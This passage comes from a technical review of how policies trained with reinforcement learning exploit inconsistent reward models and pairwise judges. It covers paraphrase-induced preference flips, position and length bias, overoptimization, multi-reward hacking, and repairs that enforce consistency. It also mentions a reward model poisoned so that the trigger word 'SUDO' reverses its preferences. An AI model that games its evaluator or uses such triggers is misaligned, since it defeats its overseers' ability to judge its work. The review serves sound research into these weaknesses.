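If the judge's verdict on a pair changes from call to call, rewards that are too high and too low roughly cancel out over many training steps, but if the judge makes the same mistake each time, a policy trained against it gets the undeserved reward each time. The policy can gain most when the mistake extends to similar answers on other prompts, because it can then learn a general habit. None of the published cycle rates separate repeatable errors from changeable ones, although doing so would only require asking the judge each question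 several times.

### Rewording that reverses a scalar reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested how easily small edits can reverse a scalar reward model's preference. It started from pairs where the model scored the better response higher, then edited both responses. If the model scored the edited versions in the opposite order, its preference had flipped, which is a contradiction between scores rather than a cycle.

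For the paraphrase test, the researchers used the reward model's gradients to find the five words or word fragments in each response that most affected the score. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite those parts without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. In another test, they added a phrase such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs, stopping at the first that flipped the preference.

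The table gives the share of initially correct preferences that flipped. The safety pairs come from a set of human comparisons that Anthropic published, and the factual pairs come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for false answers.

| Reward model | Safety, paraphrase | Safety, added phrase | Factual, paraphrase | Factual, added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
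| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
| Beaver-7B | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 31% | 27% | 28% | 24% |

The last model was the hardest to flip with these edits, but its makers had corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Inserting the word flipped its preferences on 93% of the safety pairs and 97% of the factual ones.

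The researchers searched for an edit that worked, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes a preference. A longer search would have found more. Some of the highest rates also come from models that did badly before the edits. Beaver-7B ranked only 14% of the factual pairs correctly (about 155), and the added phrases flipped all but one of them. Its few correct preferences may have been very weak.

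The added phrases may also change the meaning. Suppose one answer gives the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, followed by a warning that the answer may be misleading, while another gives the wrong date, followed by an assurance that it is correct. A person who knows the date would still prefer the first answer, but might reasonably mark it down for the false warning. The paraphrases are better evidence of a contradiction, although they relied on GPT-4o to preserve the meaning.

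A search of this kind roughly models policy training, since both select for wording that scores well. Unlike a policy, the researchers could inspect the reward model's internals and lower one response's score while raising the other's. Policy training uses only the scores of the policy's own responses, but it tries far more responses than the researchers did.

### How well the repair works

The same paper describes an attempt to correct the reward models without retraining them, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier given these features distinguished edited pairs from originals in the safety data with 92% to 98% accuracy. When given the model's ordinary activity instead, it did little better than chance on paraphrases.

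The more successful of two repairs learns a correction from the features and adds it to the reward. Training pushes the correction to restore the right order for edited pairs and stay near zero for the originals. The repair restored 81% to 100% of the preferences flipped by the added phrases and 21% to 82% of those flipped by paraphrases. On the safety pairs, it restored no more than a third for three of the four models. The corrected models still got 85% to 100% of the preferences right on the original pairs.

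The correction was less effective against edits unlike those in its training data. For one model, recovery fell from 81% to 69% on new phrases written by the researchers, and from 21% to 18% on paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that paraphrases are harder to correct for because they change features that are mixed up with real meaning, whereas a stock phrase leaves a clear trace. If so, the correction would stop a policy from ending every answer with a recommendation of itself, but not from gradually finding wording that the reward model scores highly.

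### Contradictions caused by position, length and opinion

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so the order of two responses cannot affect its scores, but the order of options inside a prompt can. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models multiple-choice questions, moved the correct option through positions A to D, and recorded how often the correct answer got the highest score. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so the position should have made no difference.

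The position of the correct option affected every model's accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. For DeBERTa, an older model, accuracy across the four positions had a standard deviation of 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the four newer models, it was between 1 and 17 points. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first. Skywork-Llama-8B, a top-ranked reward model, had a gap of 24 points on school math questions but none on another dataset, so a single figure for a model's position bias would be misleading.

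Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that tracks position and subtracting it. On multiple-choice math questions, this cut DeBERTa's standard deviation from 28 points to 4 but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at 8. On questions with the options in a sentence, it only narrowed Skywork-Llama-8B's gap from 24 points to 19. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%.

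The study also found contradictions that a policy could use more directly, since a policy controls its answers but not the order of options in a user's question. The researchers had a model write longer versions of correct solutions to math problems. One reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, scored the correct solution above a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56% of the time when it was long. For DeBERTa, the rate rose from 50% with the short version to 84% with the long one. A policy would therefore learn to be brief if trained against AllenAI-Llama-8B and to pad its answers if trained against DeBERTa.

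A user's opinion can also reverse the scores. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models gave the wrong answer the higher reward between 24% and 63% of the time. The scores clearly depended on context, because the two answers and the facts stayed the same. Subtracting a direction did not fix this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

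### Pricing incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Cycle rates and flip rates measure how often an evaluator contradicts itself, but not how serious each contradiction is. Andrews and Sarkar measure a contradiction's size by the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make from it. They apply this measure to forecasts, not to judges or reward models.

Suppose a model states a probability pᵢ for each of several events. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it, with the sizes of all the stakes adding up to at most 1. If outcome j happens, the bettor's profit is

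Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor picks the stakes that make the worst possible outcome as profitable as possible. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly. If the best guaranteed profit is zero, the probabilities are coherent. If it is positive, the bettor has a Dutch book.

The guaranteed profit is also the smallest amount x such that changing each probability by at most x can make them all coherent. In the stock forecast described earlier, the probability for the combined range was 0.0334 higher than the sum of the probabilities for its two parts. Lowering the combined probability and raising the other two by a third of that each removes the mismatch, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011.

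Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Most of their other tests used GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers were identical in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging them helped only a little. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a much larger effect. A note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%," or that the user felt optimistic, could raise the profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced it almost to zero. The model could answer coherently when given the related questions together, but not one at a time, which is how a pairwise judge gets its comparisons.

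Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the profit as a training signal, since it doesn't require correct answers. If it were the only signal, a judge could easily satisfy it by giving every comparison a probability of 50%, which would be perfectly coherent but useless.

The measure would also apply to some of the problems in this section. Against the judge that gives the first response a 60% chance in either order, a bettor who stakes half a unit against each response is guaranteed a profit of 0.1. The same method works for the reward model that scored an answer 2.0, a rival 1.5 and a paraphrase of the answer 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the answer has a 62% chance of beating the rival and the paraphrase has a 38% chance. If the answer and its paraphrase are treated as the same response, the guaranteed profit is about 0.12.

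Cycles are harder because the Dutch-book profit depends on what the probabilities mean. Suppose each probability is the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and each annotator has a ranking. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B," "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true. If a judge gives each statement 90%, a bettor can sell the judge a bet on each that pays a third of a unit if the statement is true. The bettor collects 0.90 in total and pays out at most 0.67, for a profit of at least 0.23. At 67% each, as with the three groups, the guaranteed profit is zero, but the judge is still a money pump because a policy rewarded for each revision would gain from every trip around the loop.

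## Optimization experiments: what policies do against inconsistent evaluators

A policy whose score rises while its answers get worse has exploited the evaluator, but not necessarily the evaluator's incoherence. An evaluator can go wrong even if the preferences behind its training labels are consistent. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves this for labels that follow a Bradley-Terry model, where a single lucky comparison can mislead DPO and several similar methods. Suppose a bad response would lose 90% of its comparisons but appears in the data only once and wins. The training data then favor it. With 50 such responses, the chance that at least one wins its only comparison is 99.5%, and a policy that searches for high scores may well find one.

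Two kinds of evidence would show that a policy exploits an evaluator's inconsistency itself. In a matched comparison, the policy's undeserved gain would disappear when researchers removed the inconsistency but kept the evaluator's overall accuracy the same. Researchers could also observe a policy moving around a preference cycle and collecting reward as it goes.

Experiments that compare inconsistent judges with consistent ones must match their accuracy. Suppose A is really better than B, and B is better than C. One judge gets only the comparison between A and C wrong, so its preferences form a cycle. Another gets only A and B wrong, so it ranks the answers B, A, C. Each judge is right about two of the three pairs. If the reward is an answer's win rate against the other two, the cyclic judge gives every answer 1/2, so the policy learns nothing, while the consistent judge pushes the policy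 towards B, which is worse than A. But if the policy gains 1/2 for each revision the judge prefers and loses 1/2 for each one it doesn't, the highest total reward for revising through all three answers and back to the first is three times as large with the cyclic judge. Inconsistency can therefore do less or more harm than ordinary error, depending on how the reward is calculated from the judge's preferences.

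### The overoptimization curve

The classic experiment on reward hacking dates from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold model's score showed what happened to "true" quality, which first rose and then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the formula for the curve:

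R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(policy, reference)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at log d = α/β − 1. It falls back to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is then about 7.4 times as large.

The gold model was a scalar reward model, so the preferences behind the labels contained no cycles. Overoptimization evidently doesn't need them.

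Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and two related methods. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With a loose KL limit, the models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. For DPO and one of the other methods, a trained model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was only weakly related to the quality of its own summaries. This makes a matched comparison harder to design. Two evaluators with equal accuracy on a test set may do very different amounts of harm, so their accuracy has to match on the responses that the policy writes.

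### Policies trained to find disagreement

Formenti and colleagues trained policies to look for an evaluator's mistakes. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which four language models answer each prompt, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash relabel the comparisons. This model served as the oracle, meaning its preferences counted as the truth. They then trained five small preference models, each on about 10,000 comparisons from a different set of prompts.

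These preference models can represent cycles. Each one turns a response into a point on a sphere with 16 dimensions. In the simplest version, which has two dimensions, responses sit on a circle like hours on a clock face, and each response beats any other that is less than half a turn clockwise from it. Responses at twelve, four and eight o'clock therefore form a cycle, because twelve beats four, four beats eight, and eight beats twelve. The design also guarantees that swapping two responses swaps their probabilities of winning, which rules out order effects.

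A policy can't query the oracle during training, so Formenti and colleagues rewarded it for disagreement among the five models, measured by the variance of their predicted probabilities. They first checked that disagreement indicates error. On 37,614 unseen comparisons, the models' average prediction contradicted the oracle 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 40.6% among the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement and 8.0% among the tenth with the least.

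Another measure, how close the average prediction was to 50%, identified errors slightly better, but it would have made a bad reward. All five models give 50% when they compare a response with itself, so a policy could have earned the maximum reward by copying the response it was compared against.

The search used two policies, a Leader that answered a prompt and a Follower that saw that answer and wrote another. Training rewarded the Follower and penalized the Leader when the preference models disagreed about the two answers. Both policies started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the original model served as the reference policy for each.

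After training, the researchers ran both pairs of policies on new prompts. They called a comparison high-disagreement if its variance was higher than that of 90% of the reference policies' comparisons.

| | Reference policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| High-disagreement comparisons | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Comparisons on which the ensemble reversed the oracle | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Comparisons with both | 4.4% | 9.6% |

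As intended, the search more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both wrong and easy to flag for human review. Among the trained policies' comparisons, 29.7% of those with high disagreement reversed the oracle's preference, compared with 19.4% overall.

But the trained policies produced fewer reversals overall than the reference policies. Their higher yield came from producing over three times as many high-disagreement comparisons, even though those comparisons were probably less error-prone than the reference policies'. About 44% of the reference policies' high-disagreement comparisons were reversals (4.4% divided by 10.0%), but this estimate is rough because the two percentages come from samples of different sizes. The reference policies' reversal rate may have been so high because two answers from the same untrained model are often close in quality and hard to rank.

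The 19.4% is comparable to the 34.3%, since both pairs of policies answered the same prompts under the same oracle. It is not directly comparable to the 24.3%, which is for UltraFeedback answers from a pool of 17 models, where the oracle labeled each pair once. The 19.4% is for 1,600 pairs of answers that the trained policies wrote to other prompts, and the oracle judged each pair 11 times. A single label is noisier, so some of the 24.3% may be oracle error.

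This experiment meets neither standard for exploitation of incoherence. Five preference models can disagree with one another even if each has a consistent ranking. Formenti and colleagues don't report counting cycles or repeating the search with scalar reward models. The task also differs from ordinary training because neither policy received reward for writing an answer that the evaluator preferred.

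Chasing disagreement made the Follower less useful. When the researchers froze the Leader and trained only the Follower, the Follower met every formatting requirement on 28% of test prompts, compared with 35% when the Leader was learning too. They suspect that a Follower facing a fixed opponent learns that opponent's quirks instead of how to write a useful alternative.

### Why a flexible judge may have more errors to exploit

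The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect larger errors from pairwise models. Suppose the true preferences come from a scalar reward, and annotators label every pair among K responses equally often. A scalar model pools all the comparisons that involve a response, whereas an unrestricted pairwise model estimates each pair's preference from that pair's labels alone. Formenti and colleagues' bound on the largest error is higher for the pairwise model by a factor that grows roughly as √K. At 95% confidence, their formulas give a bound about 1.9 times as high for 10 responses and 6 times as high for 100.

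Much of that extra error is cyclic. With ten responses, the cyclic part accounts for 36 of the 45 independent numbers, so if the labeling noise is about equal on every pair, the cyclic part contains 80% of the noise's squared size on average. The scalar model discards the cyclic part, but the pairwise model keeps it and so may show cycles that no annotator's preferences contain.

This suggests how incoherence could plausibly lead to exploitation, but the effect is hard to isolate because removing the cyclic noise makes the evaluator more accurate as well as more consistent. If a policy then hacked less, either change could be the reason. The argument also assumes that a scalar reward fits the true preferences, and it compares upper bounds, so a real pairwise model that generalizes across responses may do much better.

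### Searching for overrated responses

*Adversarial training of reward models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which is closer to ordinary reward hacking. As Formenti and colleagues describe it, Adv-RM trains one generator to make two reward models disagree while keeping the target model's score high. Formenti and colleagues' own search doesn't favor high scores, so it can find responses that the evaluator scores too low as easily as ones it scores too high.

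Suppose the target model gives a response 3.0 and the second model gives it −1.0, on comparable scales. The target's score may be too high, and a policy trained against the target would move towards the response. The response may also be good and the second model's score too low. Only a third source of judgment could settle which score is wrong. Because this method looks for conflicts between two models, it can find errors in a reward model whose own scores never contradict one another, so its success would not show that incoherence matters.

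### Writing-Zero: a less accurate judge and a better policy

In some of the best-documented experiments, policies trained on pairwise judges hack less than policies trained on scalar rewards. If incoherence made evaluators easy to exploit, they should hack more, since only the pairwise judges can be cyclic.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge for creative writing in Chinese. It drafts criteria for the two texts, writes a critique, and scores each text from 0 to 10. To get examples for the judge to imitate, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare pairs in both orders. Claude favored the first text about 60% of the time, so they kept only the pairs where it agreed with the human label in both orders, about half of the total. The judge trained on these examples favored the second text instead.

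Reinforcement learning then moved the judge's average preference for the first text towards 50%, because each pair appeared in both orders and the judge earned reward only for correct verdicts. Individual batches still swung back and forth, so the researchers reduced the swings by weighting correct verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favor the first text, a correct verdict for the first text is weighted by 40/50, or 0.8, and one for the second text by 60/50, or 1.2.

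Jia and colleagues don't report training a policy on the uncorrected judge, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would have exploited the order bias. A policy probably couldn't have done so directly, because it controls its text but not the position in which the judge sees it, and good and bad texts alike get the bonus for position.

Their comparison of policies is more informative. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B-Base on the pairwise judge and another on a scalar reward model. The scalar model was the better evaluator by the usual measure, picking the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs on one writing test, compared with 57.5% for the judge. Yet the policy trained on the scalar model did worse. Early in training, its answers turned into largely unreadable gibberish. It scored 2.83 on the researchers' own writing test, while the policy trained on the judge scored 3.84. Unnecessary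 explanation or self-praise made up about 22% of the length of its responses, compared with 4% for the other policy. The policy trained on the scalar model still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark, which suggests that it had also found a weakness in that benchmark's evaluator.

This is evidence against the idea that a pairwise judge is easier to exploit, but the comparison was far from matched. The two runs used different training algorithms, their evaluators had learned from different amounts of data, and only the judge wrote out its reasoning. The advantage also shrank when the starting model had already learned to write from examples. In 166 comparisons of texts from those two policies, people preferred the judge-trained policy's text 28 times and the other's 18 times, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

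*Writing-Zero* also provides rare evidence on whether a judge's errors repeat. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 59.2%. If the verdicts had been independent, each with a 57.5% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 66% of the time. Most of the errors therefore seem to recur when the judge sees the same pair again, so a policy could learn to exploit them.

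### How a reference answer hides a cycle

The effect of a preference cycle depends partly on which responses the training method compares. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two options. One compares all the policy's responses to a prompt with one another. The other makes fewer comparisons by picking a single response as a pivot and comparing the rest with it. Both show each compared pair to the judge in both orders.

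Scoring responses against a pivot gives the policy rewards without a cycle, but the choice of pivot can reverse their order. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If B is the pivot, A gets a higher reward than C, although the judge prefers C to A. If A is the pivot, C gets the highest reward. The same problem occurs when a scalar reward is fitted with one pair missing.

Jia and colleagues draw a new pivot at random from the policy's own responses each time. If A, B and C are equally common, each beats one possible pivot and loses to another, so the undeserved gains and losses cancel out over many steps. They chose random pivots for a different reason, to keep the reference from becoming outdated as the policy improved.

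### Pref-GRPO: the same scores, used differently

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the same scalar reward model and changed only how its scores became rewards. Their policies generate images from text, so the results may not carry over to language. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several images for a prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

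Policies trained this way hacked the reward in visible ways. With a reward model called UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark as the score rose. With another, HPSv2, they became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed after about 160 steps.

Wang and colleagues then used the UnifiedReward scores to compare every pair of images in a group, and used each image's win rate as its reward. The darkening became much milder. The untrained model had scored 61.3 on UniGenBench, a test of how well images match their prompts. Training on the scores directly had raised this to 63.6, and training on the win rates raised it to 64.3. Replacing the scores with verdicts from a true pairwise judge raised it to 69.5 and left no obvious artifacts.

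The paper attributes the hacking to dividing by the standard deviation, which turns tiny score differences into large training signals. Four images that score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 produce the same signals as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. This is a weakness, but it can't fully explain why win rates helped, because the win rates of those four images are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which also produce the same signals after the division.

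The two rewards differ when the scores are unevenly spaced. In the groups of eight that Wang and colleagues used, one image with an extreme score can get a signal of up to 2.65 from scores, but at most 1.53 from win rates. Win rates therefore give less reinforcement to a trick that the reward model greatly overrates. This may be why they helped, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

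Win rates calculated from scalar scores can't form a cycle, so the reward was coherent before and after the change. The experiment shows that hacking depends on how training uses a score as well as on the score itself. The pairwise judge, whose preferences could have been cyclic, gave the best results. That again counts against the idea that pairwise rewards are always easier to exploit, though the judge was a different model and may have been better for that reason.

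Pairwise verdicts are less reliable when the options are nearly the same. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project that trains models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, discusses asking a judge which is more likely to have come from a real environment, the model's prediction or the real response. When the two are almost identical, the judge's choice is an unreliable training signal.

*Pref-GRPO* also comes close to testing inconsistency by randomly flipping 10% of the judge's verdicts during training. If the judge's ranking was consistent before the flips, this would make about 9% of triples cyclic, or five of the 56 triples in a group of eight images. The policy's UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But the flips also made the judge less accurate, and they were new each time, so the policy had no lasting pattern to learn. A judge that contradicts itself in the same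 way every time could do more damage.

### When conflicting rewards are added together

Inconsistency can also enter when developers combine several criteria into one score. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) trained models on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a secondary property. In one setting, that property was a response under 200 tokens (words or word fragments). In another, it was a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems.

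The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, which solved 7.6% of the test problems within four attempts before training.

| Reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 | 63% | 4% |
| Equal mix of both | 22% | 9 | 4% | 100% |
| 90% correctness, 10% secondary | 21% | 9 | 62% | 4% |
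| Secondary reward only if correct | 58% | 175 | 63% | 4% |

The mixed reward rose during training while correctness collapsed. With the brevity reward, the model learned to skip the working and write only a guess, because a short guess can earn more than a careful solution. Suppose correctness and brevity are weighted equally, and a careful solution is right 60% of the time but always too long. It earns 0.3 on average. A guess is always short, so it earns 0.5 even if it is never right. A policy that solved every problem correctly but at length would also earn only 0.5.

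Li and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified model with a careful action and an easy one. If a rule treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone, training converges to the easy action from any starting point, as long as the careful action sometimes fails.

Reducing the weight of the secondary reward is not a reliable fix. The 90–10 mix prevented the collapse into negative answers for Qwen3-4B but not for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Part of the reason is that GRPO normalizes rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. When every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the only possible rewards are 0 and 0.1, and normalization makes that gap count as much as a gap of 1. Giving the secondary reward only when the answer was correct did work.

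The criteria conflict here, but the evaluator adds the two rewards into a single number, so it ranks all the responses in a consistent but bad order. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods for handling several objectives usually still optimize one weighted combination for each policy, so they remain open to the same kind of hacking. Training on correctness alone removes both the conflict and the collapse, but it isn't a matched comparison because it also changes what earns a reward.

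The result is relevant to handling cyclic judgments. A judge that compares some answers on correctness and others on brevity may produce cycles. A developer could remove them by scoring every answer on the sum of the two criteria, but the policy might then learn to guess.

### Looking for a policy that runs round a cycle

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment in which a trained language model gained reward by repeatedly going around a preference cycle. The searches did not cover company reports or blogs. The closest result, from Chen and colleagues, concerned policies that oscillate under cyclic preferences, but it involved no language model and no reward that accumulates with each pass around the cycle.

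The absence of examples is weak evidence that policies can't exploit preference cycles, because the usual training methods leave almost nothing to gain from doing so. With scalar rewards, going around a cycle and returning to the starting response yields no net gain. If responses are instead rewarded by their win rate against others in the same group, the average reward is always 1/2, since every win for one response is a loss for another.

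A policy trained on win rates could still cycle between kinds of response without gaining from it. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four copies of A, two of B and two of C, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 67% probability. C's expected win rate is 55%, A's is 50% and B's is 45%, so training makes C more common. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and once B dominates, A does. Researchers could look for this by recording which kinds of response a policy writes at each stage of training and checking whether they follow the judge's cycle. Self-play experiments on cyclic preferences are a natural place to look.

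A policy can gain reward from preference cycles only in a setting like the revision loop, where a judge rewards each change separately. Agents that revise their work over many steps could be trained that way, and an experiment with a small model and a judge with known cycles would take little compute.

For a carefully matched comparison, researchers could start with a pairwise judge, replace its verdicts with the closest consistent ranking, and then add errors that keep the ranking consistent until it is as accurate as the original judge on the policy's own responses. They would train the same policy on each version and have people judge the results. Training policies on repaired evaluators partly achieves this comparison if the researchers also measure how much the repair changed the evaluator's accuracy.

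## Trials of repairs that enforce consistency

If policies exploit an evaluator's inconsistency, making the evaluator consistent should improve them. Researchers have tried this by changing the evaluator's training loss, deleting comparisons that form cycles, and improving the data. Many of these trials measured only the evaluator, not a policy trained on it. They leave open whether policies improve, because an evaluator can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, for example by giving every response the same score.

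### Penalizing different scores for the same answer

Consistency regularization adds a term to the training loss that penalizes an evaluator for scoring equivalent inputs differently. *reWordBench* tried this on scalar reward models after measuring how fragile existing ones were. It took examples from the RewardBench benchmark, each pairing a good response with a bad one, and altered them in ways that shouldn't change which response is better. It then counted how often a reward model still preferred the good one.

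The researchers used 28 kinds of alteration. Some followed fixed templates, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks, or pasting the good response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A few were each specific to one subject, such as programming, where the researchers added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the wrong code.

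The benchmark's math examples had a flaw. Correct solutions always gave the final answer in a LaTeX box, and wrong ones always gave it under the heading "# Answer." Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had apparently relied partly on the format. The most accurate of seven leading scalar models lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

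To train a more robust model, the researchers used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate individual responses, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s, and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term measures the error in predicting the rating, and the second penalizes any gap between the two scores. The main experiments used a penalty strength of α = 10. For comparison, the researchers treated each paraphrase as an extra training example with the same rating, which replaces the second term with (r(x, y′) − s)².

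Suppose people rated an answer 2.0. The table gives the loss for three possible reward models.

| Score for the answer | Score for the paraphrase | Loss with the penalty | Loss with the paraphrase as extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |

Under the penalty, getting the answer right and the paraphrase wrong costs ten times as much as underrating both. With extra data, underrating both is the worse mistake. The penalty thus favors consistency over accuracy when a model can't achieve both, and the results show some of that cost:

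| Category | Original accuracy, standard | Original accuracy, with penalty | Accuracy after alteration, standard | Accuracy after alteration, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Code and math | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On difficult chat, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy after alteration, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original examples. On safety, the model with the penalty was more consistent but less accurate on both original and altered examples. The researchers note that HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples. They also argue that accuracy on altered examples is the better guide to quality, since a model can do well on the originals by learning quirks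 like the answer format. This argument is convincing for the math problems, but it doesn't help defend the safety result, because accuracy on the altered safety examples fell too.

The penalty also helped with alterations that the model had never trained on. Across all alterations except paraphrases, the average drop shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3 on chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on code and math. But for paraphrases of code and math examples, the drop grew slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.5. The penalty may therefore make a reward model less sensitive to surface features in general, instead of teaching it to recognize paraphrases.

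*reWordBench* also tested how the regularized reward model affects a policy's output. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. In a second test, they fine-tuned the policy on responses chosen this way. A language model judge preferred the results from the regularized reward model more often in every setting, choosing them in up to 59% of comparisons, with some ties. This is encouraging, but choosing the best of 64 responses puts much less pressure on a reward model than a long run of reinforcement learning. The judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favored a reward model trained on its own wording.

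### Similar questions with different answers

Consistency can also mean that a reward model's preferred response changes when a small change in wording changes the right answer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, two years before *reWordBench*. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that need different responses. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

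Contrast Instructions gives a reward model two tests, using two questions and the answer to each. The model passes the first test if it scores the first question's answer higher than the second question's answer when both follow the first question. It passes the second if it scores the first answer higher after the first question than after the second question. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B passed these tests 53.6% and 49.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while people passed about 82% of the time. The tests measure a kind of accuracy as well as consistency, because a model that gave every response the same score would do perfectly on a paraphrase test but fail both of these.

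Shen and colleagues tried two repairs that need little computation. ConvexDA makes five copies of each training response, replacing some words with synonyms, and trains on one of the most distinctive copies instead of the original. RewardFusion averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples, weighted by similarity. If a response scores 2.0 and the only close match scores 1.0 with a similarity of 0.95, the combined score is about 1.5. Together, the repairs raised the pass rates only to 57.3% and 54.1%, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed.

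To test whether policies benefited, the researchers used a stronger repair, fine-tuning a reward model on examples in the benchmark's format. They then used reinforcement learning on Stack Exchange questions to train one policy with this model and another with the standard one. Human raters scored the answers to 500 questions from 0% to 100%. Average usefulness was higher with the repaired model, at 57.8% compared with 50.9%, while factual accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.0% compared with 49.1%.

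This is one of the few trials in which people judged policies after full reinforcement learning. However, the repaired reward model was trained on extra examples of which answer belongs to which question. Those examples could have improved the policy even if consistency itself made no difference.

### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains pairwise judges to give stable verdicts. For each pair of responses, the judge writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict of −1 for the first response or +1 for the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds. If the sum is positive, the new label favors the second response, and if it is negative, the first. Verdicts that match the new label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn −1. Critiques that resemble the others get a small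 bonus if their verdict also matches the label.

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favor the first response, giving an average of −0.25, but three of the four earlier labels favored the second, giving an average of 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the new label favors the second response and training penalizes the judge's current majority verdict. This keeps the judge from drifting if the earlier labels were right, but preserves their error if they were wrong.

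On five benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of a judge based on Qwen3-8B from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels. Without the earlier labels, accuracy fell slightly to 70.4%, so rewarding the judge's current agreement was not enough. A smaller judge also became less sensitive to order. When a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders, its average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 65.2%.

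Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training pairs, leaving out those that the judge already got right every time, although they describe the method as needing no human labels. Their benchmarks test judges, not policies trained on those judges. The method also compares verdicts only on the same pair, so a judge that always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would count as perfectly consistent.

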